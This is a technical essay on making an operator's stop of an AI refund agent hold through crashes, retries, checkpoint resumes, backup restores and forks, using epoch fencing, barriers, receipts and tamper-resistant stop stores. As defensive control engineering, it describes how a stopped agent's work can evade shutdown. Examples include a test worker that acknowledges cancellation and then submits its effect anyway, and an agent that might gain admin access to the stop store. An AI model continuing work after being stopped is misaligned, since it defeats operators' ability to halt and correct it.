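The service must compare the epoch and write the refund in a single atomic step. Otherwise, it could check epoch 7 against a minimum of 7, pause while another request raises the minimum to 8, and then record the refund, which is the same problem client 1 had. Locking the row prevents this by making every refund fall either before or after a change to the minimum.

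The minimum must be on disk, because a payment service that restarts with an empty memory has no reason to refuse epoch 7.

The service should read the epoch from the signed access token, not from a field that the agent fills in. Fencing tokens protect against programs that are late, but not against programs that send false numbers. If a faulty agent could choose its own epoch, it could write 8 and get past the check, or write nine million, which would raise the minimum and lock out every legitimate request.

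### A barrier without a successor

In ordinary fencing, client 2's first request fences off client 1 by raising the stored number. After a stop, there is no client 2, so when the operator retires epoch 7, nobody sends a request with epoch 8 and the payment service's minimum stays at 7. When the proxy's retry arrives at 12:05, it passes the check.

A demonstration supplied with etcd, a store for coordination data, shows that revoking a client's lease is not enough to block its writes unless the storage also checks them. The user starts client 1, revokes its lease by hand, and runs client 2, which writes to a separate storage process. When client 1 resumes and tries to write, the storage process rejects the write with an error message comparing client 1's version number with the one from client 2's write.

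The stop command has to take client 2's place. It sends each resource a higher number with no work attached:

```
install_barrier(scope, retired_epoch):
    begin transaction
        lock the row for scope
        row.minimum = max(row.minimum, retired_epoch + 1)
    commit
    confirm to the stop command
```

Taking the maximum makes the command safe to repeat, even after epoch 8 has begun.

Alternatively, each resource can read the stop record whenever a request arrives. This adds one read per refund, and the resource must reject requests when the record is unavailable. Even a linearizable read leaves a gap if the record is in another system. The payment service could read it just before the stop, find nothing, pause, and accept the refund three seconds later. Keeping the record in the same database as the refunds closes the gap, because one transaction can then read the record and accept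 the refund.

Chubby's caching suggests another solution. When someone changes a file, Chubby delays the change until every client that might have a cached copy has discarded it or let its cache lease expire. If the shop handled the stop record this way, the stop would not complete until every resource had discarded its cached "running" status. Before discarding it, each resource would also have to finish or abandon any refund it had already checked.

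Barriers require a complete list of resources, because the stop command can't install a barrier at a resource that isn't listed. If each resource checks the shutdown record itself, no list is needed, but every resource must be programmed to make that check.

### Fencing by hand in Kafka and Ceph

Kafka, a system that stores and delivers streams of messages, lets an administrator fence a program that has no successor. *KIP-98 Exactly Once Delivery and Transactional Messaging*, by Gustafson, Junqueira and colleagues, describes how a producer, a program that writes to Kafka, can register under an identifier that stays the same across restarts. Each new instance that registers raises the epoch, and Kafka then refuses the previous instance's writes.

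The administrator's command, `fenceProducers`, uses the same mechanism. According to Apache Kafka's *FenceProducers API returns "unexpected error" when successful*, it sends the request that a new producer would send, and that request causes the fencing. In effect, the command registers as the successor and then does nothing. Apache Kafka's *KAFKA-14657* includes a log entry in which Kafka refuses a fenced producer because its epoch, 0, is lower than the last one seen. In that case, the command had returned an error because the producer had a transaction open, but the fence was in place.

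Kafka's fencing keeps a program from writing only until something restarts it. The new instance registers under the same identifier, receives the next epoch and starts writing. Gustafson and colleagues intended this, because they wanted only one producer active at a time and wanted it to be able to recover after a crash. Chubby also picks a new epoch automatically whenever a new server takes over. An epoch that advances on every start can block an old process, but it can't prevent a new one from resuming the work.

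Ceph, a storage system that spreads data over many machines, comes closer to a durable stop. An administrator can evict a misbehaving client, which puts it on a blocklist. According to its documentation, the client ordinarily can't reconnect until someone unmounts the file system and mounts it again, or an administrator removes the blocklist entry. A script that remounts file systems automatically could still reconnect the client's machine.

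The blocklist also takes time to reach the programs that store the data. In a fix to the Linux client for Ceph, Dryomov explained that a storage program might not receive the new blocklist until well after the command to block a client had completed. In the meantime, a blocked client that was still running could overwrite newer data. With the fix, the client that ordered the block labels its later requests with the new list's epoch, and each request waits until the list is in force at the storage program it is sent to.

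This protects the new client's data, but it depends on later requests. A storage program that receives none could keep accepting the blocked client's writes for a while, which may do little harm if nobody else is using the data. But a late refund does harm whether or not another agent has taken over, so the stop command needs a confirmation from every resource.

### Epoch 8 waits for a person

When the operator stops the refund agent, epoch 7 ends and the payment service's minimum accepted epoch becomes 8, but nobody yet has authority to act in epoch 8. The issuer checks the stop record before granting a token, and it signs tokens for epoch 8 only after an authorised person has recorded a restart.

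Suppose the issuer and the stop record share one database, so that a single write retires the epoch and ends the issuing of tokens.

| Time | Event | Minimum at the payment service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:01 | The stop record retires epoch 7 | 7 | The issuer refuses new tokens |
| 12:00:02 | Host B sends a refund with epoch 7 | 7 | Accepted |
| 12:00:04 | The payment service installs its barrier | 8 | The operator receives the acknowledgement |
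| 12:05:00 | The proxy retries a refund with epoch 7 | 8 | Refused |
| 14:00:00 | A manager records an authorised restart | 8 | The issuer signs tokens for epoch 8 |
| 14:00:10 | The agent sends a refund with epoch 8 | 8 | Accepted |
| 14:03:00 | A process that has been paused since noon sends a refund with epoch 7 | 8 | Refused |

If the restarted agent reused epoch 7, the payment service would have to lower its minimum, and the refund at 14:03 would go through. Apache Kafka's *KIP-890 Transactions Server-Side Defense* describes a related problem, in which a delayed message from an aborted transaction could end up in the producer's next transaction.

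All three copies of the agent share epoch 7, so the epoch doesn't stop hosts A and B from both paying job 4417. To prevent that, the shop needs a separate fencing token for each job, which goes up whenever another worker takes over the job. Each request then carries both numbers, and the payment service checks the epoch first. Automatic recovery may raise a job's token but must never raise the epoch.

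### Proving that an epoch is over

With one payment service, the operator can look up the refund that slipped through at 12:00:02. If the agent has also used a batch-payment service, a scheduler and other agents, each of them may have passed work on, so it is harder to be sure that epoch 7 has ended. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that either certifies that the epoch has ended or reports why it can't. They call the certified state *root-scoped quiescence*. A root is a source of authority, such as the shop's grant to the refund agent, and only work that depends on the retired epoch of that root has to end.

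The protocol starts with a *cut*, a single durable transaction in the issuer's ledger. For the refund agent, the cut retires epoch 7, advances the counter to 8 and freezes two lists: every service and message channel that epoch 7 work could reach, and every message already sent between services under epoch 7. Advancing the counter does not give anyone authority in epoch 8; that requires a separate grant.

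After the cut, nobody can obtain, delegate or enlarge authority under epoch 7. But a program that already has such authority can still use it at any service that hasn't yet installed a barrier. Each service installs its own barrier when it receives proof of the cut, because a cut that took effect everywhere at once would need one transaction spanning every company involved.

Each service records its barrier in the same log as the effects it accepts, so every effect is either before or after the barrier. Nobody has to compare clocks or sequence numbers from different companies to determine the order. The service refuses any effect under epoch 7 that comes after its barrier.

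Once the barrier is in place, the service must issue a receipt for each effect it accepted before the barrier. The receipt identifies the operation, the authority behind it, and the log positions of the acceptance and the barrier. This covers the refund at 12:00:02, which the payment service accepted after the cut, and anything it had accepted earlier but not finished.

The receipts are necessary because these effects are real even though their authority has been retired. If the certificate ignored them, the operator could believe that no refund went out after 12:00:01, although host B paid one at 12:00:02. An accepted item could also produce more than one effect. If the agent set up a weekly payment at 12:00:02, the service would have accepted it before the barrier, but the payments would continue for months. The service therefore has to show that each accepted item can lead only to the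 effects listed in its receipt. This also prevents a later payment from being treated as part of an earlier one.

A certificate can exist while a payment is still pending. Zhu and Wang date an effect from when it is accepted, so a refund that the payment service accepted at 11:59 and scheduled for 14:00 gets a receipt and still goes out. The operator can at least use the receipt to identify which refund to cancel.

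### Messages in flight

Two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. Suppose the helper program on host A has sent a batch of refunds to the batch-payment service. Host A reports that it has sent everything, and the batch service reports that nothing has arrived. A second later, the batch arrives and the service pays the refunds.

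Zhu and Wang give every message between services a unique identifier. Each message must reach one of three outcomes: a listed service accepts it as a task that it then accounts for, a barrier refuses it, or an enforced deadline expires. If *T* is the list of messages frozen at the cut, *S* the messages that senders report, and *D* the messages with a final outcome, the protocol requires

*S* = *T* = *D*.

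Comparing message identifiers reveals lost and duplicated messages. Counting messages would not be enough, because the totals still match if one message disappears and the network delivers another twice.

### Work with another source of authority

The VERA rule preserves authority as long as one valid path remains, so it doesn't suit payments that need two approvals. Zhu and Wang also handle these payments by recording, for each piece of work, every minimal set of roots that would authorise it.

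An ordinary refund might have two such sets, {refund agent} and {returns desk}, and either is enough. A large refund might have only one, {refund agent, finance desk}, which requires both members. When the operator stops the refund agent, the ordinary refund may be able to continue under the returns desk, but the large one can't, even though the finance desk's approval is still valid.

The protocol also records which set the work is using, and the work doesn't switch automatically just because an alternative exists. Once such a job has the new approval it needs, one atomic transaction makes the switch. If the switch took two steps, a crash between them could leave the refund with no authority, or recorded under one authority while using the other.

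The definition excludes only the retired epoch, so the refund agent's own epoch 8 could provide the replacement authority after an authorised restart. The agent would then need a new decision before it could pay a refund left over from the morning.

### Three verdicts

The verifier combines the reports from all the listed services and returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
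|---|---|---|
| Not quiescent | Reliable evidence identifies something still open | The scheduler lists an unfinished refund under epoch 7 |
| Indeterminate | No open item is known, but evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory | The batch service has not confirmed its barrier |
| Quiescent | Every service has a barrier, and every task, message and earlier effect has been accounted for | All reports are complete and agree |

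A known open item takes priority over missing evidence. If the scheduler lists an unfinished refund and the batch service is unreachable, the verdict is "not quiescent", so the operator has something to fix immediately.

Only a verdict of "quiescent" produces a certificate. A timeout, a majority vote or the agent's own report that it has stopped can't change either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". The order of the reports doesn't affect the result, and neither do duplicates. If a service sends two conflicting reports for the same item, the verifier records the conflict and doesn't replace the earlier report with the later one.

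### The seventeen tests

In a suite of 17 test cases, Zhu and Wang included a worker that acknowledged a cancellation and then submitted its effect anyway. The first three rows below show the runs with this worker. It had scheduled the effect before the controller made a cut or installed a barrier, so differences in when the work was created can't explain the results.

| Measures in place | Runs | The late effect |
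|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged cancellation only | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Cut without a barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and barrier | 2 | Refused both times |
| Cut and barrier, then a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Cut and barrier, with a stale process | 1 | Refused |

In the restart test, the program rebuilt its ledger from disk and the barrier was still in force. In the stale-process test, a second process had opened the ledger before the cut and could have acted on its old copy. The code required that process to lock the ledger and reload the current state before deciding, so it found the barrier and refused the effect.

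The other ten cases tested the bookkeeping. In one, the test resource accepted an effect before the cut and another between the cut and the barrier, and the verdict became "quiescent" only after both had receipts. Two cases with missing evidence remained indeterminate. In another, the ledger refused work that needed two roots but presented only the one that was still valid.

All 17 cases matched the outcomes that Zhu and Wang had registered, and a separately written checker confirmed every one. They then altered recorded traces in 44 ways, such as by moving a message to after the cut, and recalculated all the checksums so that a simple integrity check would pass. The checker rejected all 44. These results are good evidence that the code follows the protocol's rules. No outside service took part, so the results don't establish that a real payment company could supply the barriers and receipts.

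### The assumptions behind a certificate

The proof of the general guarantee uses eleven assumptions. Nine are needed for safety, meaning that the verifier never issues a false certificate. The other two are needed only to show that a certificate eventually arrives. They require that services recover, messages reach an outcome and the remaining work is finite.

The safety proof assumes that each service puts its barrier and its accepted effects in a single order, keeps its barrier through crashes, and reports every relevant effect. The issuer must control every grant of authority, and every task must carry an accurate record of the authority it uses. The proof also assumes that nobody can forge a signature and that the services don't fabricate their reports.

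The hardest assumption to meet is probably that the frozen list includes every route to an effect. If a listed service can't provide evidence, the verdict is indeterminate, so the operator knows about the gap. But if the helper program has the login for a gift-card service that isn't on the list, the verifier won't request a report from that service. The certificate would read "quiescent" while the helper was still sending gift cards. New tasks are less of a problem, because the protocol covers a task created after the cut as long as it runs on a listed service.

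### Services that can never be certified

Suppose the refund agent has also sent transfers through an outside bank whose interface only accepts instructions. The bank may have finished all the transfers, or it may be holding one back that it will pay on Saturday. The shop receives the same replies in both cases.

Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can correctly judge both a bank that has finished and one with a transfer still waiting, because the evidence is identical. Any rule that certifies the stop in the first case will also certify it in the second, and a randomized rule will issue a certificate with the same probability in each. A rule that never issues a false certificate must therefore return "indeterminate" in both cases.

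The bank could resolve this by providing a complete list of pending transfers, which would distinguish the two cases, or by using a fence to reject the waiting transfer, which would make both cases safe. It could also enforce an expiry time, so the shop would know how long to wait. A cancellation request that the bank only acknowledges would not resolve it, and neither would a week without transfers, because a delayed transfer could be set for the following week.

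The shop can put its own gateway in front of the bank and install the barrier there. This blocks any transfer the gateway hasn't yet forwarded, but it can't recall one the bank already has. The outcome of such a transfer remains uncertain until it appears in the shop's account or someone at the bank confirms that nothing is pending.

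## Checkpoints and backups that predate the stop

A restore can undo a stop that the operator carried out correctly. The refund agent's latest checkpoint dates from 11:58 and the stop from 12:00, so the checkpoint has no record of the stop. Restoring the 02:00 backup can do more damage, because it may overwrite the database that holds the stop record.

### Where to keep the record and when to read it

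A stop record survives a restore only if the restore doesn't include it, so it must be stored outside everything it governs. For the refund agent, this means it can't be in the checkpoint, the shared database or the disks of hosts A, B and C. If an administrator rolls host A back to yesterday's disk image, systemd's mask and Docker's stop flag disappear, because both are files on that disk. A separate database doesn't help if it shares a disk volume with the agent's data and the shop backs up the whole volume. The record needs its own storage, backups and accounts, so that a script restoring the agent's data can't change it.

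A program can still read a well-placed record too early. Suppose host B starts a new process at 11:59:50. The process reads the record, finds no stop, and spends 20 seconds loading a large checkpoint. The operator orders the stop at 12:00:00, but the process starts work at 12:00:10 because it relies on its earlier check. Loading the checkpoint can also overwrite a correct result. If the process stores the result in a variable that the checkpoint also contains, loading resets the variable to its 11:58 value. The process must read the record after restoring its state and before its first effect.

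The record's address also has to come from outside the restored data. HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and issues credentials, keeps the addresses of its own machines in its database. HashiCorp's *Vault fails to unseal after snapshot restore* describes a case where someone restored a copy of that database onto a second cluster while the first was still running. Machines in the second cluster then tried to join the first. An agent could make a similar mistake if its restored settings pointed to a retired stop store that still listed it as running.

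### Resuming from the 11:58 checkpoint

Suppose the operator writes the stop record to a separate store and then kills the agent. At 12:01 a recovery script starts a new process on host A.

1. The process loads the 11:58 checkpoint, in which the €40 refund is unpaid and the current epoch is 7.
2. It reads the stop record, which shows that the operator retired epoch 7 at noon.
3. It exits without paying and leaves the checkpoint unchanged for someone to examine.

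Without the second step, the barrier at the payment service would still refuse the €40 refund, but the restart guarantee would have failed.

The checkpoint is still a hazard after the authorised restart at 14:00, because it shows the €40 as unpaid and the stop record now permits work in epoch 8. If the agent relabels everything it loads with the current epoch, it will use a valid token to pay the customer a second time. Restored work should keep the epoch in which the agent saved it and wait until someone has checked it against the bank's ledger and approved it for epoch 8.

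### Restoring the 02:00 backup

Suppose the stop record, the token issuer's data and the agent's data share one database. The database fails at 12:03, and a script restores the 02:00 backup.

| Item | Just before the failure | After the restore |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the agent | Stopped, epoch 7 retired | Running, epoch 7 authorised |
| Refund requested at 01:30 and paid at 09:15 | Paid | Pending |
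| Token issuer | Refuses the agent | Signs tokens for epoch 7 |
| Minimum epoch at the payment service | 8 | 8, because the payment service has its own database |

Failing closed doesn't help here, because it keeps the supervisor down only when the record is missing or unreadable. This record is complete and readable, but it is ten hours old and still permits the agent to run. The re-read rule doesn't help either, since every later read returns the same old record.

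The payment service would still refuse refunds under epoch 7, but any resource without a barrier would accept the agent's requests.

Because the stop record is in a separate store, the restore rolls back only the agent's work. The 01:30 refund is pending again, but the agent and the issuer both find that epoch 7 is over.

Restoring only selected items can also preserve the stop record. HashiCorp's *Recover a secret* explains how to load a Vault snapshot alongside the live data and recover single items without resetting the whole cluster. The shop could recover an accidentally deleted refund this way without changing its stop records. But this requires a working database, which the shop no longer has at 12:03.

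### A single-use token that came back

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 report of this problem in Vault (issue 28378 in its bug tracker). A user had created a snapshot with a single-use token. After a restore from that snapshot, the token was back in the database and nobody could revoke it. Presumably Vault copied its database before recording that the token was spent.

A full restore can also remove a credential created after the snapshot. HashiCorp tells administrators who rebuild a cluster to sign in with a new root token, which is temporary because the snapshot will overwrite it. The restore would presumably also erase a stop that an operator had already entered on the new cluster.

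In tests by Zheng and colleagues, checking credentials against a server-side record of their use prevented their reuse after a restore. In the Vault case, the administrator restored the server's own record too, so it did not provide this protection.

### Six properties of a correct resume

A framework that saves checkpoints also needs rules for how a program resumes from one. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proposes six such rules.

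| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Recovery continues from the last durably recorded state, or rebuilds exactly that state from the log |
| Effect exactly-once | An effect happens at most once on a branch, whatever interrupts, crashes and resumes occur |
| Fork determinism | If a user deliberately resumes one checkpoint with several different answers, each branch follows its own answer |
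| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects invalid state with an error and doesn't save it |
| Consume-once | At most one resume can use up an interrupt, and a stray repeat has no effect |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical logs make the same decision about what to skip and what to repeat |

An *interrupt* here is a planned pause, usually for a person's approval. A *branch* is one line of execution from a checkpoint.

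A framework could satisfy all six properties and still resume a stopped agent, because none of them refers to a stop. Recovery determinism is compatible with a stop if the stop record counts as part of the durable state that determines whether recovery goes ahead. Otherwise, recoveries at 11:59 and 12:01 could start from identical logs, and blocking only the second because of a stop issued between them might seem to violate determinism.

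Khan also requires that runs eventually finish, since a framework that refused every resume would otherwise pass. A specification that includes stops would need to exempt stopped runs from this requirement.

### Tests of five agent frameworks

Khan tested releases that were current in July 2026. Most tests used ordinary code in place of a language model, so the results didn't depend on what a model happened to write. Counters recorded each effect, and the tests with durable storage also recorded it in a ledger outside the framework's database.

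| Framework | Main findings |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Keeps completed work after an interrupt but repeats it after a crash. Ignores a second, different answer at the same checkpoint. Saves invalid state without an error. |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Passes with a two-step approval. With its `wait_for_event` method, repeats the earlier part of a step, as its documentation warns. |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeats completed work after a restore, although its checkpoint documentation says otherwise. |
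| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Can't resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it repeats nothing and finishes nothing. |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Adds no effects when a program loads the same state twice, and rejects tampered state with an error. |

No two frameworks had the same profile, so a team that moves an agent between them can't assume resuming it will work the same way.

The CrewAI result matters most to someone checking whether a stop worked. In one test, CrewAI saved a checkpoint after a step completed. The next step failed, and after the restore CrewAI ran the completed step again. The framework's counter still ended at 11, the correct total, because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its initial values, but the outside record showed that the effect had happened twice. If the step had paid a refund, the customer would have been paid twice and the agent's own records would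 have looked correct.

### Repeated work after SIGKILL

Khan's LangGraph test waited until LangGraph had saved the result of a completed task, then killed the process with SIGKILL, the same signal the operator used in the refund example, and resumed the run in a new process. LangGraph ran the completed task again, and the ledger went from one effect to two. According to its documentation, LangGraph saves such results so that successful steps don't run again.

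To check that the timing of the kill wasn't unusual, Khan tried every possible point in a short run with two tasks, using a separate test to kill it after each of its five saves. LangGraph repeated completed work after each of the first four kills. By the fifth save, the run was already complete.

A newer checkpoint might therefore not have stopped the shop from paying the €40 twice. Even if the agent had saved the payment result at 11:59:01, LangGraph could have repeated the payment if the agent was killed before the whole run finished. LangGraph did keep completed work when a run paused at a planned interrupt. Killing the agent without a stop record is thus a particularly bad way to stop it, because the kill can trigger an automatic restart and makes the restarted agent more likely to repeat payments.

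### One approval and sixteen effects

Khan also tested what happens when several processes resume the same interrupted run. Suppose a manager approves a refund once, but a network retry delivers her answer to two hosts at nearly the same moment. In the equivalent test on LangGraph, two processes sharing a database both carried out the approved effect in all ten repetitions. LangGraph's saved state recorded only one branch afterwards.

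When 16 processes started together, one approval produced 16 effects in all ten runs. At €80 per refund, that would be €1,280. Across 400 runs with between 2 and 16 processes, LangGraph carried out 2,628 effects instead of 400. The same failure occurred on a machine with a single processor core and between two machines sharing a database over a long-distance link.

This happens because LangGraph doesn't durably record the answer to an interrupt as used until the approved step finishes, so any process that resumes before then still finds the interrupt open. The window for duplicates is therefore as long as the step. When the step took two seconds, four resumes spread over one second all produced the effect. If an approved refund first needs a 20-second call to a language model, a duplicate resume at any point in those 20 seconds could pay the refund again.

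Khan first tried to fix this by letting only one process claim the answer when LangGraph saves it. The losing process got an error, but only after it had carried out the effect. Khan then moved the claim to the point where LangGraph loads the checkpoint, so the database accepts one claim and refuses the rest before any step runs. With this change, exactly one effect occurred in all ten repetitions on each of two databases.

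LangGraph uses the same function to display a paused run and to resume it, so viewing the run can use up the claim. For this reason the fix is optional, and a program has to indicate when it is only inspecting a run.

### What the results imply for a stop

The failed repair shows why a stop check should run when a checkpoint is loaded, which is also where the re-read rule puts it. LangGraph determines what to do from the checkpoint it loads and writes to the storage layer afterwards, so a check in the code that saves checkpoints could report a violation only after the refund had gone out. Unlike a claim, the stop check only reads a record, so triggering it by displaying a paused run would do no harm. A stop can still arrive between the load and the payment, and only the barrier at the payment service can block the payment in that case.

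The duplicate effects are another reason for a stop record to name the work rather than a process. If three hosts resume the same run, an operator who relies on LangGraph's saved state will find only one branch and may kill only one process.

A pending approval can also restart a stopped agent. In every framework tested that could pause for an approval, the pause survived a SIGKILL, and the run continued correctly when the answer came. Users normally want this. But suppose a refund was waiting for approval at noon, and at 16:00 a manager who hasn't heard about the stop approves it. Her approval restarts the refund agent for that one payment. She decided only about the refund, so her approval shouldn't count as an authorised restart.

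Even a system that recovers reliably needs a stop record. Khan ran the same kind of workload on DBOS, a durable execution engine. It passed every test, although it took 2.9 to 5 times as long to respond to an approval. Unless such an engine checks for the stop, it will also finish a refund that the operator wanted to prevent.

None of these tests recorded a stop and then tried to resume the work. Khan's earlier *Stop Means Stop* tested whether a stop prevents further effects. Neither the tests nor that paper shows what a framework does when a stop is followed by a crash and then a resume. The simulated crashes also affected only processes and left the database intact, so they don't cover a restore from the 02:00 backup. The tests don't measure how often duplicate effects occur in practice.

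### Protecting the stop store from its own backups

A separate stop store also needs backups, and someone may restore an old one. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) states that protected software that restarts must either recover its last stored state or halt when it detects tampering. It therefore needs a way to recognise an old copy.

A *monotonic counter* is a number in hardware that can only go up. Each time the stop store changes, it raises the counter and saves the new value with its records. If the counter is at 42 but the saved value is 30, the records are out of date and the store rejects them.

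*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) points out that this simple scheme can fail after an ordinary crash, because the machine may lose power after raising the counter but before saving the new records. The counter then reads 42, but the newest records on disk carry the number 41, so the software rejects them forever. If a stop store fails closed, this would keep every agent down, including the healthy ones.

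Memoir replaces the count with a summary of every request so far. If *r*ₙ is the *n*th request and *H*ₙ the summary after it, then

*H*ₙ = Hash(*H*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data and Hash produces a short fingerprint. Finding a different history with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible. The latest summary is in protected memory that survives a power cut and that ordinary software can't change.

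Suppose the operator's stop is request 42. The system first saves the request to disk next to the records from request 41. Memoir then writes *H*₄₂ to protected memory and carries out the request. If the power fails before the new records reach the disk, the system gives Memoir the old records and request 42 after the reboot. Memoir calculates their summary, finds that it matches *H*₄₂, and carries out the request again, which restores the stop. Repeating the request is safe because the software is *deterministic*, so the same request always gives the same result. If someone gives Memoir records from the 02:00 backup, the summary doesn't match and Memoir refuses them.

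Parno and colleagues built Memoir on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many computers. The chip's protected memory lasts about 100,000 writes, so a program that wrote once a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. A second version of Memoir writes to this memory only twice per boot but needs a backup power supply.

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) avoids special memory by spreading the counter over several machines. It runs on Intel SGX, a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine's software. The researchers first measured SGX's own counters, which were slow and wore out. Someone could also delete them all by reinstalling Intel's software or removing the motherboard battery.

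In ROTE, a program that changes its state sends the new counter value to a group of other machines. After a restart, it asks them for the value and compares the answer with its saved state. To tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* unreachable ones, the group needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

machines, so four are enough for one of each. According to Matetic and colleagues, the only way to defeat the protection is to reset every machine in the group to its initial state.

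| Protection | Time per change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| TPM counter | 30 to 68 ms on the chips tested | The standard guarantees only one increase every five seconds |
| SGX counter | 80 to 250 ms | Wears out after about 1.05 million writes |
| Memoir, basic version | 76 ms extra | About 100,000 writes to protected memory |
| Memoir, optimised version | 59 ms extra | Needs a backup power supply |
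| ROTE | 1 to 2 ms on a local network | Needs a group of machines |

These limits are serious for a busy database but hardly affect a stop store. If the shop records ten stops and restarts a day, 100,000 writes will last about 27 years, and nobody will notice an extra 76 milliseconds.

Replacing the hardware is the harder problem. A counter on one machine is lost if that machine is destroyed, and a legitimate move to another machine can also leave it behind. Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018), in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*, noted that an earlier method for moving a protected program did not transfer its stored data and counters. SGX's counters are no longer an option, according to *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026).

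Memoir and ROTE are designed to resist an attacker who controls the machine's operating system. The shop may need that protection if the agent, or someone who benefits from its refunds, could gain administrator access to the stop store. The shop can use a simpler version of ROTE's idea to guard against an accidental restore, because the payment service already keeps a minimum epoch outside the store. If a restored stop record authorises epoch 7 but the payment service's minimum is 8, the issuer can detect the conflict and refuse to sign tokens. The machines that hold such numbers shouldn't share a backup schedule, since restoring them all to the same night would erase every copy of the newer value.

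If the shop loses the stop store and has only an old backup, it should start the new store with every agent stopped. Someone can then reauthorise each agent under a higher epoch than any resource has recorded.

### Forks and other copies

A stop record for one run doesn't cover a copy of that run under another identifier. Suppose the operator stops run 31 of the refund agent. Later, to find out what went wrong, a developer starts a new run, called a *fork*, from run 31's 11:58 checkpoint. If the fork is numbered 32, the stop record for run 31 doesn't match it, and the fork pays the pending €40.

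The exactly-once property doesn't prevent this, because Khan counts effects separately on each branch, so a user who asks for two branches is asking for the later steps to happen twice. For effects that must never repeat, Khan recommends an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the payment service detect duplicates. The key should come from the refund's job number, because a key based on the run would change when the run is forked.

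A framework may also be unable to tell whether a second resume is a deliberate fork or an accidental repeat. Khan proves that no framework can handle both correctly if the request doesn't state which it is, because the framework would have to create a new branch for a fork and do nothing for a repeat, given identical information. A stop check avoids this difficulty because it refuses the resume in both cases.

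To make that refusal possible, the record should name the refund agent as a whole, and every fork should inherit that scope from its parent. If an operator wants to stop only one run, each fork needs a list of the runs it came from, and the check should refuse any fork whose list includes a run covered by a stop. A copy with no such list should stay down until someone identifies it.

Copies of the stop store are more dangerous than copies of the agent. Two agents that read the same current record will both find the stop. But if an old stop store starts running again on a restored machine, the operator's order can reach one store while the agent reads the other. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* warns that designs often use a counter to protect against old data but neglect copies running at the same time.

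The programs that use the store can help detect a split. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017), clients jointly track a store's history, and each can check when enough of the others, typically a majority, have acknowledged its request. The method needs no hardware counter, so the store can move between machines. A test database kept 72% to 98% of its speed. For the stop store, each host and the payment service could save the highest record number it has received and reject any answer with a lower one.

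Even testing a backup can create a live copy of the agent. If the shop restores the 02:00 backup on a spare machine to check that it works, the restored agent may find pending refunds and a usable key, and start paying them. HashiCorp recommends isolated hosts for test restores of Vault, and the shop should likewise cut the spare machine off from the payment service before starting the restore.

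## Making sure every recovery path checks

Even if a stop record survives every crash and restore, a recovery path that doesn't read it will start the refund agent anyway. The shop can add a check to each recovery path or before each effect, so that no refund goes out without passing it. Each approach covers a weakness of the other, so the shop should use both.

### Checks on paths and checks on effects

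A path check runs before work starts, and only path checks can provide the restart guarantee. The supervisor on host A reads the stop record before it launches the agent, and a worker reads it before taking a job. If the record covers the agent, nothing starts, so the shop doesn't pay for language-model calls whose results it can't use.

Each recovery path needs its own check, because a single path without one can restart the agent. If a team has ten paths and a 98% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, assuming independent mistakes. The number of paths also grows as engineers add tools. An engineer who writes a script to resubmit stuck jobs probably won't think of it as a way to restart a stopped agent, and so may leave out the check.

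An effect check runs when something asks a protected resource to act, no matter what started the work. It depends on complete mediation, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975 that requires a check on every access to every object, during recovery and shutdown as well as normal operation. They were also wary of programs that remember the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. One check at the payment service covers refunds from all ten paths, the helper program, and the proxy. But if the agent can also send gift cards, the gift-card service needs its own check.

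An effect check can reveal restarts, though it doesn't prevent them. If requests under epoch 7 keep reaching the payment service after the stop, something is probably still running or has started again. The payment service can log the sender of each request it refuses, which helps the operator find the path that lacked a check. A missing effect check stays hidden while the path checks work, because no payment requests are sent that would expose it.

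### An inventory for the refund agent

The shop can't add a check to a path it doesn't know about, so it needs a list.

| Recovery path | What it starts or continues | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| systemd on hosts A, B and C | The agent's process | Before each start |
| Kubernetes' replica count | A replacement copy | In the agent's start-up code |
| Deployment tool | The number of copies set in Git | Before the tool changes the count |
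| Queue redelivery | Job 4417 | Before a worker takes any job |
| Checkpoint resume | The run saved at 11:58 | After loading, before the first step |
| Durable execution | A half-finished workflow | After replay, before the next new step |
| Backup restore | Refunds pending at 02:00 | Before the restore script starts the agent |
| Late approval | A refund that was waiting for a manager | When her answer arrives |
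| Scheduler | A batch planned for later | When the batch falls due |
| Retry | A tool call or model request that failed | Before each new attempt |

The helper program and the network proxy keep running without restarting the agent, so they aren't on the list, and only an effect check covers them.

Recovery paths inside the agent's own program are easy to miss. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a checklist for the software that runs an agent, warns that tools, retries, approval requests and helpers may still be active when a stop arrives. If the program is waiting to retry, it may treat the stop as another failure. If an approval request is still on the screen, a late click on "Allow" can run the step. The checklist therefore requires that once the program accepts a stop, it withdraws every open approval request and starts no new tools or model requests. These race conditions are hard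 to rule out by testing. One of the checklist's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause.

To find the other paths, the shop can search for everything that can launch the agent's program, add a job to its queue or use a credential for the payment service. It can then match every process start and every refund in a month of logs to a path on the list. Any that don't match came from an unlisted path. The logs can't replace the search, because a path such as a backup restore may not have run that month.

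Agent frameworks don't always offer a good place for a check. *Airlock* (2026) compares their built-in controls. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and iterations. It has a hook that runs before each tool call, but some errors in the hook let the call go ahead. A stop check placed there could fail open if it crashed because the stop store was unreachable. In A2A, an operator has to list an agent's tasks and cancel them one by one, so she could miss a task created after she made the list.

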